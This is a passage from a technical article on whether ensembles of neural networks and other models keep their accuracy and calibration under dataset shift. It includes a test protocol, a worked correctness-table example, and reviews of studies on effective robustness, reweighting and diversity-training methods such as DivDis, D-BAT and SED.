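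The same limits apply to other baselines. If the best of the three members is wrong on only 5% of inputs, a limit of 6% doesn't guarantee the vote will beat that member. Sampling error matters too, because the double fault is an estimate. If its confidence interval extends to 3%, the upper limit for three members rises from 6% to 9%, and most of the guaranteed gain disappears.

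## Testing whether the gain holds on shifted data

A double fault rate measured on a test set limits the vote error only for inputs from the same source. A hospital that buys a new scanner therefore has to measure its ensemble again, because expectations are a poor substitute. In *When Does Dynamic Ensembling Pay Off?*, Zhou and Lin (2026) studied regression, where models predict numbers instead of classes. Before testing five shifts, they recorded whether they expected an ensemble to benefit from weighting its members differently in different regions of the input space. They were wrong about two. They expected little or no benefit for a shift in gas turbine data, but it produced the largest benefit in their collection.

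### A test protocol

1. Freeze the members, the combining rule and any calibration settings before looking at a single shifted label. Choose the baselines at this point too: the member with the highest in-distribution accuracy, and a single larger model that costs as much to run as the ensemble.
2. Choose shifts that resemble the intended use, such as images from another hospital, a later year or a different camera.
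3. Label a random sample of inputs from each shift, by the rule that will apply in use. Run every member and the larger model on all of them, and save their answers and probabilities.
4. Make a correctness table for each shift and one for in-distribution data. From each table, report the accuracy of every member, the mean double fault, GD, CFD, the disagreement-error ratio, and the gain over each of the three baselines.
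5. Give every figure a 95% interval by resampling whole rows of the table. Calculate the ensemble's accuracy and the baseline's accuracy on the same resample before subtracting.
6. Compare the lower end of the interval for the gain with the smallest gain that would justify the cost of the ensemble. Set that minimum before the test.

Freezing the ensemble before the test prevents the builder from using the test data to pick one that scored well by chance. Suppose a builder tries 20 ensembles on shifted data, none has a true gain, and each measured gain has a standard error of half a percentage point. If the measurements are independent, the largest of the 20 measured gains will average about 0.9 percentage points.

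The best member needs the same care, because the ranking of members can change under a shift. Suppose three members score 92%, 90% and 88% in-distribution, but 66%, 71% and 73% on shifted data, where their vote scores 72%. The vote is 6 points better than the member a builder would have picked, and 1 point worse than the member that turned out to be best. The decision should rest on the first figure, since nobody could have known beforehand which member would do best on the shifted data. Both figures are still worth reporting, because a large difference between them means that a few labels from the new source could help more than an ensemble would.

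Artificial corruptions such as blur are convenient because the images keep their labels and the tester can vary the severity. But Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, warn that findings on artificial shifts may not hold on realistic ones. Their eight tasks include changes in mammography scanner, tissue staining protocol and wildlife camera location. Corrupted images are a reasonable addition to such data if rain or dirt on the lens is likely in deployment.

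Testing under a shift that changes only the class frequencies requires no new inputs. The tester can calculate each error rate within each class and average the results, using the new frequencies as weights.

Results for different shifts should stay separate, because an average can hide a shift that removes the gain. Testing many shifts also makes it more likely that at least one will show a gain by chance. A simple correction for ten shifts is to use 99.5% intervals instead of 95% intervals.

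### One ensemble under two shifts

In the following constructed example, three members classify 1,000 inputs from each of three sources in a two-class problem. Within each source, all members have the same accuracy, so the mean member and the best member give the same baseline. The disagreement-error ratio uses distinct pairs of members.

| | In-distribution | Shift A | Shift B |
|---|---|---|---|
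| Inputs with no member wrong | 785 | 355 | 600 |
| Inputs with one wrong | 150 | 450 | 100 |
| Inputs with two wrong | 45 | 135 | 100 |
| Inputs with all three wrong | 20 | 60 | 200 |
| Accuracy of each member | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy of the vote | 93.5% | 80.5% | 70% |
| Gain in points (95% interval) | 3.5 (2.6 to 4.4) | 10.5 (9.1 to 11.9) | 0 (−0.9 to 0.9) |
| Mean disagreement | 0.130 | 0.390 | 0.133 |
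| Mean double fault | 0.035 | 0.105 | 0.233 |
| GD (95% interval) | 0.65 (0.59 to 0.71) | 0.65 (0.61 to 0.69) | 0.22 (0.19 to 0.25) |
| CFD | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Disagreement-error ratio | 1.30 | 1.30 | 0.44 |

In shift A, all three failure counts are three times their in-distribution values, as they would be if the hard inputs became three times as common and nothing else changed. GD, CFD and the ratio therefore stay the same. The vote still removes 35% of the members' errors, but the members make three times as many, so the gain triples.

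Members are as accurate in shift B as in shift A, but the vote is no more accurate than the average member. It overrules a single wrong member on 100 inputs and a single correct member on another 100, so the two effects cancel out. Each member makes 200 more errors than it does in-distribution, 180 of them on inputs where the other two also fail. A new scanner could have this effect if it leaves a mark on some images and no member saw such a mark in training.

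Member accuracy alone can't distinguish shift A from shift B, and disagreement alone can't distinguish shift B from the original data. The members split two to one on 195 inputs in-distribution and on 200 in shift B, so mean disagreement hardly changes. It is the same whichever side of the split is right, and it doesn't count the inputs on which all three members are wrong. An alarm based on disagreement, which is appealing because it needs no labels, would not have gone off under shift B.

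The Q-statistic would mislead in a different way. If failures are spread evenly over the members, the mean Q is 0.75 in-distribution, 0.16 in shift A and 0.94 in shift B. The rise in shift B correctly reflects the loss there, but Q is also sensitive to the number of easy inputs, which makes the members look far more diverse in shift A.

Resampling whole rows makes the intervals for the gain much narrower. The vote and the members mostly succeed on the same inputs, so their accuracies rise and fall together from sample to sample. The in-distribution gain is 3.5 ± 0.9 points with this paired calculation, but the interval would be ± 2.0 if the two accuracies were treated as independent.

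The gain under shift B is 3.5 points lower than in-distribution, with a 95% interval of 2.2 to 4.8 points for the drop, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 100 inputs from each source and the same proportions, the interval would run from −0.5 to 7.5, which includes zero, and the test could not have established that the gain had dropped.

### Effective robustness

An ensemble can beat its members on shifted data simply because it was already more accurate on in-distribution data. Abe and colleagues report that Taori and colleagues (2020) and Miller and colleagues (2021) found a similar pattern in single networks, whose accuracy on shifted data often rises almost linearly with their in-distribution accuracy.

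Taori and colleagues therefore introduced effective robustness, which is accuracy on shifted data beyond what this line predicts. Four steps are enough to estimate it:

1. Test many ordinary single models on in-distribution data and on the shifted data.
2. Fit a line that predicts the second accuracy from the first.
3. Use the line to predict the ensemble's shifted accuracy from its in-distribution accuracy.
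4. Subtract this prediction from the ensemble's measured accuracy on the shifted data.

Suppose the line for single models is

shifted accuracy = 70 + 1.5 × (in-distribution accuracy − 90),

with all values in percent. The members of the constructed example lie on it, since they score 90% in-distribution and 70% under either shift. For a single model as accurate in-distribution as the vote, at 93.5%, the line predicts 75.25% on shifted data.

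| Vote accuracy on shifted data | Gain over the members | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 80.5%, as in shift A | 10.5 points | 5.25 points |
| 75.25% | 5.25 points | 0 |
| 70%, as in shift B | 0 | −5.25 points |

An ensemble can be more accurate than its members under a shift without having any robustness of its own, so the two claims need separate tests. In the middle row, the vote is more accurate than its members, but a single model with the same in-distribution accuracy would do just as well.

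If an ensemble and its members all lie on the line, the gain under the shift equals the slope times the in-distribution gain, here 1.5 × 3.5 = 5.25 points. This gain is larger in points, but the vote removes only 17.5% of the members' errors, half the in-distribution share. Because equal gains in points can mean very different shares of errors removed, a report should make clear which measure it uses.

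Effective robustness can't be calculated from the members' correctness table alone, because it also depends on how other single models perform under the shift. In shift A, the failures of single models in general may have tripled, as the members' did. A single model at 93.5% would then fall to 80.5%, the line would have a slope of 3, and the ensemble's effective robustness would be zero instead of 5.25 points. The ensemble's GD and its gain over the members would be the same either way.

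Few builders have the dozens of trained models needed to fit a line relating in-distribution accuracy to accuracy on shifted data. A practical substitute is to compare the ensemble with one larger model that has about the same in-distribution accuracy. The difference in their accuracy on shifted data is a rough estimate of the ensemble's effective robustness. Retraining the larger model from a few different random initializations shows how much of that difference is due to its initialization.

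### Deep ensembles stay on the line

According to Abe and colleagues, an early study, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia and colleagues, 2019), found that deep ensembles preserved accuracy and reliable probabilities on shifted data better than other methods. A common explanation was that networks agree on familiar inputs because they share training data, but diverge on unfamiliar inputs, where the data doesn't constrain them. If so, averaging their predictions would help most under a shift.

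Abe and colleagues tested whether this amounts to effective robustness. They established the relation for single models using 137 networks of 32 designs trained on CIFAR-10 and 78 networks trained on ImageNet. They also trained five copies each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and of three designs on ImageNet, and formed ensembles by averaging the probabilities of four copies at a time. The shifted data included CINIC-10 and ImageNetV2, a newer set of photographs collected by the same procedure as ImageNet.

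Ensembles were more accurate than their members on the shifted photographs, but they fell on the same line relating in-distribution accuracy to shifted accuracy as the single networks did. When lines were fitted separately to ensembles and single networks, their coefficients differed by at most 1%. Results were similar for the Brier score and cross-entropy, although the relation between in-distribution and shifted cross-entropy was less linear.

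Ensembles that mixed different designs had no effective robustness either. To build them, Abe and colleagues sorted the 137 and 78 networks by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from networks of similar accuracy. Three methods that use less compute by imitating an ensemble within a single network also had no effective robustness.

The close match between four ResNet-18 networks and one wider network also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of CIFAR-10. Both had a Brier score of about 0.210 there, up from 0.084 on the original test set. Their per-photograph improvements over a single ResNet-18 had a correlation of 0.76, compared with 0.81 on the original set.

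Abe and colleagues also examined the explanation that members diverge on unfamiliar inputs. The variance of the members' predictions was higher on shifted photographs, but individual members were also less certain on them, which accounted for the increase. At a given level of individual uncertainty, the variance was nearly the same on familiar and shifted photographs. The differences were either a few percent at most or not statistically significant.

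This is strong evidence that deep ensembles have no special robustness on these image sets. It is also reassuring for someone who already has an ensemble. If ensembles stay on a rising line, they keep their advantage over their members after the shift, and a complete loss as in shift B should be rare on data of this kind. But an average trend can't rule out such a loss for a particular ensemble or an untested shift.

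Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to neural networks, and suspect that it depends on the networks being large enough to fit their training data perfectly. They don't expect all of it to hold for ensembles of weaker members, such as random forests. They still regard ensembling as a dependable way to improve accuracy, since training one network that matches an ensemble isn't always easy.

### When single models do not share one line

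*Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles* (Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch, 2023) tested single networks on ImageNet photographs with and without artificial lines drawn over the images. The table shows results for four of the twelve networks.

| Network | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy with lines |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B7 | 74.8% | 51.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.9% | 35.0% |
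| ViT-Base | 80.9% | 61.3% |
| ResNeXt-101 | 82.9% | 51.9% |

EfficientNet-B7 is one point less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean photographs but 16 points more accurate on photographs with lines. ViT-Base, a transformer, has a similar advantage over ResNeXt-101, a convolutional network. No single trend line fits such data well, so effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line. An ensemble of transformers would lie far above a trend line fitted to convolutional networks, but so would each of its members. The single models used for comparison should therefore belong to the same families as the ensemble's members, to isolate the effect of combining them.

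For their main experiment, Rosales and colleagues trained 14 networks, ranging from small convolutional designs to transformers, and formed all 364 possible ensembles of three. They measured each ensemble's gain over its most accurate member.

On clean ImageNet photographs, some ensembles that averaged their members' raw scores beat their best member, and others did not. When the same ensembles took a vote instead, the vast majority did worse than their best member. Under both combining rules, ensembles whose members disagreed more tended to gain less.

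Rosales and colleagues then tested the averaging rule on ImageNetV2 and on photographs with four corruptions: lines, water drops, plasma patterns and a checkerboard. The trends were similar. Many ensembles still did worse than their best member, and the members' mean accuracy predicted the gain on corrupted photographs better than disagreement did. Rosales and colleagues class ImageNetV2 as in-distribution, so by their definition its results aren't evidence about shift, although Abe and colleagues class it as shifted.

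Rosales and colleagues didn't hold the members' accuracy constant, so the negative relation between disagreement and gain doesn't show that diversity is harmful. A weak member raises disagreement and also pulls the ensemble's accuracy below that of its best member. The experiment does show that picking members of different designs without regard to their accuracy is a poor way to beat the best member on clean or corrupted photographs.

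Rosales and colleagues object that Abe and colleagues studied only independently created members. They argue that such members should be expected to fail together because independent development doesn't force different design choices, and Littlewood and Miller's model predicts rarer joint failures only when the choices differ in suitable ways. This is a real limit of the study. Some of its ensembles mixed designs, but none of its methods trained members specifically to fail on different inputs.

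However, the 364 ensembles also consist of independently trained networks, so they can't answer the question. Rosales and colleagues also trained members jointly to make different predictions, but this did not make the ensembles more resistant to corruption. A better way of training members might still produce effective robustness, but testing this would require comparing the resulting ensembles with single models of equal in-distribution accuracy.

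### Calibration under shift

Many systems use an ensemble's probabilities as well as its answers, for example to send uncertain cases to a doctor. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error, which is the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence, weighted by group size.

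Roschewitz and colleagues formed random ensembles of three networks for each of their eight tasks. Under the natural shifts, the ensembles were better calibrated than their members were on average, whatever the calibration method. Ensembles of networks that started from large pretrained models were much better calibrated than ensembles of networks trained from scratch.

The order of calibration and averaging also mattered. Temperature scaling, a common way to calibrate a network, divides its raw scores by a constant before converting them to probabilities. The tester chooses the constant using in-distribution data. On several tasks, scaling the ensemble's averaged prediction gave the best calibration in-distribution, but scaling each member before averaging gave better calibration on shifted data.

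Part of the reason is probably that averaging lowers confidence. On any input, the highest averaged probability can't exceed the average of the members' highest probabilities. If the members are calibrated and 90% accurate, their mean confidence is 90%, so the ensemble's is at most 90%. If the ensemble is right on 93.5% of inputs, its mean confidence is at least 3.5 points too low. Scaling the averaged prediction removes this underconfidence. Under a shift, the underconfidence helps because accuracy often falls faster than confidence.

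A calibration method that helps single networks can harm an ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues added unrelated photographs of textures to the data used to set the temperature, about one for every ten ordinary examples. This substantially improved the calibration of single networks under shift, but it often made the calibration of ensembles worse, both in-distribution and under shift. They therefore recommend calibrating an ensemble's members on ordinary data alone.

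These results are compatible with those of Abe and colleagues because the two studies used different baselines. Roschewitz and colleagues compared ensembles with their own members, while Abe and colleagues compared them with single networks that were equally well calibrated in-distribution and found that the ensembles had no advantage under shift. Abe and colleagues had to use a squared version of calibration error, because the usual version, measured in-distribution, was a poor predictor of a single network's calibration error on shifted data. Calibration error therefore needs to be measured again on shifted data, even when it is low on the original test set.

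### Larger ensembles for more severe shifts, in regression

*Ensembles of Random Partition-Based Models under Covariate Shift* (Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly, 2026) gives a theoretical reason why ensembles can beat their members. Its results concern regression under shifts that change how often inputs occur but not the average label for a given input. Each member divides the input space into random cells. To predict the value at a point, the ensemble averages the labels of the training examples that share a cell with that point in at least one member, weighting each example by the number of members in which it does.

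When a shift makes a rare region of the training data common, one member's cell there may contain very few training examples, which makes that member's prediction noisy. Other members divide the space differently, so the members' cells together contain more examples.

Clemens-Sewall and O'Reilly work this out for inputs between 0 and 1. In use, all values are equally likely. In training, the density of inputs is (α + 1)xᵅ, where a larger α means a more severe shift. With α = 2, a tenth of the inputs in use lie below 0.1, but only one in 1,000 training examples does.

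With α or fewer members, the analysis's upper bound on the ensemble's variance is infinite. With at least α + 2 members, the ensemble's error is guaranteed to shrink at the best possible rate as training data accumulate. When α = 2, this guarantee holds for four members but not for two. A smaller ensemble may still perform well without the guarantee.

The theory supports the claim that ensembles beat their members, but it doesn't show that ensembles are necessary, because a single method that averages the labels of all training examples within a fixed distance reaches the same rate. The members' random cells are sometimes very small, and the ensemble corrects for this. It can't correct a mistake that all members share about how labels depend on inputs, because the model assumes that this relationship stays the same.

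### Adjusting the weights with a few shifted labels

A builder who has some labels from the new source can also use them to reweight the members. In *Robust Satisficing Ensemble*, Cetinkaya, Agirman and Tekin (2026) propose a way to choose weights for frozen classifiers before the shift is known. They warn that members can fail together under shift, so that a fixed combination makes the same errors.

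Their method considers changes in class frequencies. The builder sets a tolerable loss for the usual class frequencies. The method then looks for weights with the lowest fragility, which is the smallest number κ such that

loss ≤ tolerable loss + κ × distance from the usual class frequencies

for every possible set of frequencies. Cetinkaya and colleagues report better results than several established methods on text classification tasks. The formula assumes that the loss within each class stays the same, so it offers no guarantee against a new scanner that makes one class harder to recognise.

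Zhou and Lin study dynamic ensembling in regression, where the weights depend on the input. For each shift, they froze five models of different types and drew 512 labelled examples from the new source. They divided the input space into eight regions by clustering, then asked whether separate weights for each region beat the best single set.

They fitted both kinds of weights on four fifths of 205 labelled examples at a time and estimated the gain by comparing the losses on the remaining fifth. Over 12 combinations of data set and shift, the rank correlation between this estimate and the gain on separate test data was 0.98. It fell to 0.83 when they added four more combinations. When they fitted and compared the weights on the same examples, the correlation over the original 12 was only 0.36, so labels used to fit the weights are a poor basis for estimating the gain from them.

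Disagreement among the models had a correlation of only 0.02 with the gain from regional weights. This is consistent with the exact result for squared error, which concerns the gain of a plain average over the mean member, because Zhou and Lin measured the additional gain over the best fixed weights. In simulations, that gain appeared only when the shift affected regions differently and a different model remained accurate in each, and general disagreement is not evidence of either condition. The gain was also close to zero with 64 labelled examples and became substantial only at 256.

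Zhou and Lin add a safeguard for deployment that is useful for any ensemble. They fit six alternative ways of combining the models on 215 labelled examples and compare each with fixed weights on another 92. They then take the largest mean improvement and subtract 2.42 standard errors to allow for having tried six alternatives. If the result is above zero, they use the alternative with that improvement. Otherwise, they keep the fixed weights.

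They ran this procedure three times on each of four new data sets. It kept the fixed weights in 10 of the 12 runs and reduced the loss by 11% and 16% in the other two. Of the 72 alternatives considered, 40 would have increased the loss, one of them to 30 times the loss with the fixed weights. Twelve runs on four data sets are limited evidence, and the margin is an approximation that doesn't guarantee safety in small samples.

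The same rule applies to a vote, where the improvement on each input is the difference in correctness between the vote and its baseline. The rule is cautious, so it can reject a useful ensemble when the sample is small. In the constructed example, the vote gains 3.5 points in-distribution. A sample of 92 inputs with the same proportions would have a standard error of 1.5 points. Subtracting 2.42 standard errors from the gain gives a lower limit of −0.1 points, so the rule would narrowly reject the ensemble. With 1,000 inputs, the lower limit would be 2.4 points and the ensemble would pass.

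## Choosing and training members that fail on different inputs

Under shift B in the constructed example, all three members were wrong on 200 of 1,000 inputs, so no vote among them could correct those errors. Correcting them requires different members. The simplest way to get a different member is to train the same network again from a new random initialization. A builder can also change the training data, the network's design or the training objective, or reward members for disagreeing.

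### New random starts and resampled data

Training the same design twice from different random weights produces two different networks, which may classify inputs near a decision boundary differently. Inputs that are hard for the design tend to be hard for both networks. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk, 2021) compares two such ResNet-50 networks, each about 76% accurate on ImageNet. Exactly one of the two was right on 8.5% of the photographs, which implies that both were wrong on 19.6% and that the second network repeated 82% of the first's errors. If their failures were independent, both would have been wrong on only 5.7%. Combining the two raised accuracy by 1.1 percentage points but took twice the computation to train and run.

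In bagging, each member's resample contains about 63% of the distinct training examples. Decision trees can change a great deal when a few examples change, so bagged trees make different errors. Random forests make the errors differ more by restricting the features each tree can use. Both methods make each tree less accurate, but combining the trees more than makes up for the loss.

For large neural networks, this trade usually fails. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Jeremy Nixon and others in which an ensemble of networks trained on resamples was no more accurate than one network trained on all the data. Leo Breiman, who introduced bagging, found in 1996 that it helps learners whose predictions change with the training set but doesn't help stable ones (cited in Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, 2023).

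### Different designs, objectives and pretraining data

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compared 82 networks and paired many of them with the same ResNet-50. For the main analysis, they kept only partners with 74% to 78% accuracy, so that gains from a partner's accuracy wouldn't be mistaken for gains from diversity. They calibrated every network by temperature scaling and averaged the raw scores. The table shows some of the pairs. The joint failure rates follow from the accuracies and the share of photographs that exactly one network gets right.

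| Partner of ResNet-50 | What differs | Partner's accuracy | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 76.2% | 8.5% | 19.6% | 77.3% |
| ResNet-50 with label smoothing | Training settings | 76.2% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 77.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Design | 76.9% | 11.4% | 17.8% | 78.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Design | 74.6% | 14.7% | 17.3% | 78.9% |
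| SimCLR | Objective | 75.6% | 12.8% | 17.7% | 78.4% |
| CLIP-S | Objective and data | 75.7% | 16.9% | 15.6% | 80.4% |
| ALIGN, without fine-tuning | Objective and data | 75.5% | 23.0% | 12.7% | 83.4% |

SimCLR learns from unlabelled ImageNet photographs by matching altered copies of the same picture. CLIP and ALIGN learn to match pictures with text from the web, so they differ from ResNet-50 in both objective and data. Changing both reduced shared errors far more than changing the random initialization or training settings did. ALIGN repeated 53% of ResNet-50's errors, and combining the two networks gave accuracy 7 points higher than either achieved alone. They still failed together more than twice as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

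Part of the gain came from confidence that better matched which network was right. When only one of two networks is right, the average picks the right answer only if that network is sufficiently confident compared with the other, which a table of correct and incorrect answers doesn't show. From the figures in the table, the average picked the right answer on about three fifths of such photographs for the two ResNet-50 networks and about four fifths for ResNet-50 with ALIGN. CLIP-S did better on man-made objects and ResNet-50 on nature, and each tended to be more confident where it alone was right.

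A much weaker partner can help if it is different enough. ResNet-50 improved by about 1.5 points when Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues added a version of CLIP-S that was only 63% accurate. But a weak partner can also do harm, and equal weights are a poor choice when one member is far better than the other. In the same paper, adding ResNet-50 lowered the accuracy of ViT-G/14 from 88.9% to 88.4%, and that of another network from 90.2% to 89.0%.

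None of these measurements used shifted data. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tested on ImageNet itself and on Pascal VOC, a set of photographs in 20 classes. On Pascal VOC they trained a new final layer on the networks' combined features, which tests how well the features transfer to a new task rather than how well an ensemble performs under shift. Since CLIP-S and ResNet-50 specialise in different classes, a shift that changes how common those classes are would probably change the gain from combining them.

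The cost depends mainly on whether somebody else has already trained the networks. Few builders could train a network like ALIGN, but running a published network with different origins costs no more than running another one of the same size. Networks with different origins can still fail on the same inputs, as Ron and colleagues' coding agents did.

### Diversity or better members?

Abe and colleagues, whose 2022 study found no effective robustness in deep ensembles, asked in 2023 how much accuracy a builder should give up for diversity. They formed 1,050 mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet, each from four networks with similar performance, and compared their cross-entropy with that of ensembles of a single design.

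At a given level of member performance, mixed ensembles were slightly better. However, stronger networks made more similar predictions, and the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks even though they had little diversity. The same held on CINIC-10 and on corrupted ImageNet photographs. In contrast, Abe and colleagues found that the most diverse random forest was the best.

This is compatible with the 7-point gain with ALIGN because the two studies address different questions. Abe and colleagues drew networks at random from a large pool, where few combinations would be as different as ResNet-50 and ALIGN. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues held accuracy nearly constant, so they never compared a dissimilar partner with a much more accurate one. A builder should therefore select members for accuracy first, and among equally accurate ones prefer those with different pretraining data and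 objectives.

### Rewarding disagreement on the training data

Negative correlation learning, which Yong Liu and Xin Yao developed in the 1990s, trains all members at once and rewards each for differing from their average. For a numerical target y, member i with prediction fᵢ minimises

(fᵢ − y)² − λ(fᵢ − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the ensemble's prediction and λ sets the strength of the reward. Averaging over members gives the mean member error minus λ times the variance of the predictions. By Krogh and Vedelsby's identity, this equals

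(1 − λ) × mean member error + λ × ensemble error.

The loss weights the members' average squared error by 1 − λ and the ensemble's squared error by λ, so members train independently at λ = 0 and only the ensemble's error counts at λ = 1. Suppose the true value is 10. If two members both predict 12, the loss is 4 for any λ. If they predict 12 and 8, each is still off by 2, but their errors cancel in the ensemble's average, so the loss falls to 2 at λ = ½. When λ is above 0, training each member requires the others' predictions, so a builder can't train members separately or add one later without further joint training.

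The same idea can apply to classifiers, with other losses and measures of diversity. Abe and colleagues tried four measures, including the variance of the probabilities that members assign to the correct class. They trained 574 ensembles, nearly all with four members, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet. The table counts the ensembles whose accuracy was outside the normal range for standard training.

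| | Better | No clear change | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity encouraged | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| Large networks, diversity encouraged | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Small networks, diversity discouraged | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Large networks, diversity discouraged | 37 | 78 | 40 |

Elsewhere Abe and colleagues give a slightly lower success rate for the first row, 73% of 86 ensembles. The counts include many strengths of reward, so they don't measure how often a well-tuned reward would help. The contrast between small and large networks is still clear, with an eight-layer ResNet counted as small and an 18-layer one as large. On the full ImageNet, an ensemble of three 18-layer networks was 71.5% accurate with standard training, 71.1% with a moderate reward for diversity and 70.2% with a strong one. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.1, a shifted test set.

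Abe and colleagues attribute the harm to the test inputs on which the reward increased disagreement. A standard ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. This was also true for small networks, but large networks make more correct, confident predictions that added disagreement can make worse. An ensemble of ResNet-50 networks made about 55% of its ImageNet predictions with at least 90% confidence, and about 95% of those were correct.

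If every member gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, more spread can only come from lowering a member's probability, which lowers the average. Numerical predictions have no such ceiling, so an overestimate can cancel an underestimate. If this explanation is right, rewarding diversity should help large networks trained on squared error with unbounded outputs. Abe and colleagues tested 16 such ensembles, and 12 improved. They also tried label smoothing, which makes networks less confident. It reduced the harm from rewarding diversity but didn't reverse it.

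A network that fits its training data perfectly makes no training errors that could be made to differ from those of the other members. Members can disagree on a training example only if at least one of them is wrong. This suggests encouraging disagreement on other inputs.

### Disagreeing away from the training data

In one chest X-ray collection, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain in the chest. A classifier could learn to recognise the drain instead of the disease, and would then miss untreated patients. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, use this case to explain why independently trained networks may still fail on the same inputs. Recognising the drain and recognising the disease both fit the training data, and every network may learn the easier one.

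Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which makes its own predictions. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled data from the new source, and it minimises the sum of three terms:

1. the ordinary classification loss of every head on the labelled data;
2. the mutual information between each pair of heads on the unlabelled data, which is zero if one head's answers give no information about the other's;
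3. a penalty for any head whose class frequencies on the unlabelled data depart from the expected ones, which prevents a head from giving the same answer everywhere.

Lee and colleagues penalise mutual information between the heads' answers rather than simply rewarding different answers. In a two-class problem, one head could earn that reward by giving the opposite of the other's answer on every unlabelled input, while using exactly the same features. Such a pair would have maximal mutual information.

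To select a single head, DivDis then finds the unlabelled inputs on which the heads differ most, obtains their labels, and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. With two heads, Lee and colleagues normally use 16 labels. In a setting where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, DivDis with four labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128. A DivDis training step takes about twice the usual computation.

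Selection is essential here because such heads can score well on diversity and still not be worth averaging. Suppose 100 photographs show cows and camels. One head classifies by the animal and is right on all of them. The other classifies by the background and is wrong on ten, including one of a cow on sand. The heads never fail together, so GD and CFD are both 1, their maximum. But no combination can beat the first head, and averaging gives the wrong answer wherever the second head is wrong and more confident than the first.

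D-BAT, which Matteo Pagliardini and others proposed in *Agree to Disagree* (2022), trains a first network in the ordinary way. It then trains a second to classify the labelled data correctly while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data from elsewhere. For each unlabelled input, let p₁ and p₂ be the probabilities that the two networks give to the first network's answer. The penalty is

−log(p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)).

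D-BAT's disagreement loss is 1.71 if both models give a class a probability of 0.9, and falls to 0.20 if the second model gives it 0.1. In their review of earlier work, Abe and colleagues report that D-BAT raised accuracy by about 1 point on five of six data sets and by less than 10 points on the sixth.

Both methods depend on suitable unlabelled data. In the X-ray example, the data would have to include patients for whom the drain and the disease point to different answers. If every unlabelled patient with a collapsed lung also had a drain, nothing would lead one head to rely on the disease and another on the drain. If a good network classifies the unlabelled inputs correctly, the penalty can teach the second network to get them wrong.

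*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) introduces SED, a method that removes the need for unlabelled data by applying D-BAT's penalty to the training set, with more weight on hard examples. An example's weight is the ensemble's loss on it divided by the square of the average loss in its batch. If the average is 0.5, an example with a loss of 2 has a weight of 8, and one with a loss of 0.1 has a weight of 0.4. Early in training, when the average loss is high, all weights are low.

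To save time, SED applies the penalty to one random pair of members per batch and trains only the last two layers of a pretrained network. Rubinstein and colleagues tested it on ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they are hard for ResNets), ImageNet-R (drawings and other renditions), and ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs).

| Average of five members | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-C, mild | ImageNet-C, severe |
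|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, for comparison | 85.4% | 37.9% | 44.7% | 75.6% | 38.5% |
| New random starts | 85.4% | 39.9% | 46.3% | 75.7% | 38.6% |
| DivDis | 85.1% | 36.3% | 41.8% | 77.2% | 40.2% |
| D-BAT | 85.1% | 37.8% | 45.2% | 77.2% | 40.3% |
| SED | 85.3% | 43.0% | 48.7% | 77.3% | 40.7% |
| SED with all pairs in every batch | 85.1% | 37.6% | 44.9% | 77.0% | 40.2% |

SED beat new random starts by about 3 points on ImageNet-A and 2 on the other shifted sets. On ImageNet-A, it gained 4.7 points over its own best member, compared with 2.0 for new random starts. On severely corrupted photographs, it gained only 0.3 points over its best member, so nearly all of its improvement over new random starts there comes from better members rather than from combining them. The random-start baseline is also weak, because its members share all but the last two layers.

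The last row casts doubt on the explanation, because the ensemble with the penalty applied to every pair in every batch was no better than a single network on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Rubinstein and colleagues remark that random pairing sometimes produces diversity without any penalty. Much of SED's gain on these two sets may therefore come from the random pairing, perhaps because members then learn from different batches. In a test with ResNet-18, SED and new random starts differed in accuracy by at most 0.2 points on every set.

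In these tests, DivDis reached 41.8% accuracy on ImageNet-R when it used unlabelled images from ImageNet-R for disagreement, and 45.2% when it used images from ImageNet-A. If these figures are correct, learning to disagree on a set of images made the ensemble worse at recognising them. The evidence is weak, however, because the accuracies printed for the ImageNet-A run are identical to those for D-BAT on all five test sets, which may be a copying error.

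Rubinstein and colleagues compared averaging with picking the best member in hindsight. They used Waterbirds, a small data set in which the background usually reveals the type of bird, and measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it was lowest.

| Four members | Best member | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.5% | 72.0% |
| DivDis | 87.2% | 78.3% |
| D-BAT | 78.3% | 78.3% |
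| SED | 83.5% | 80.6% |

DivDis produced the best single member but lost 9 points when its members were averaged. It suits someone who can obtain a few labels from the new source and use them to select a member, as Lee and colleagues intended. SED is the better of the two for averaging, at least on this data set.

It is also easy to train members that disagree in useless ways. Rubinstein and colleagues tuned one five-member ensemble to detect corrupted photographs. Its members nearly always gave five different answers, and its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 1.0%.

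### When every member is wrong and the average is right

Averaging, unlike voting, can be right where every member is wrong, as the two-member example in the first section showed. Suppose three members classify a photograph of a cat:

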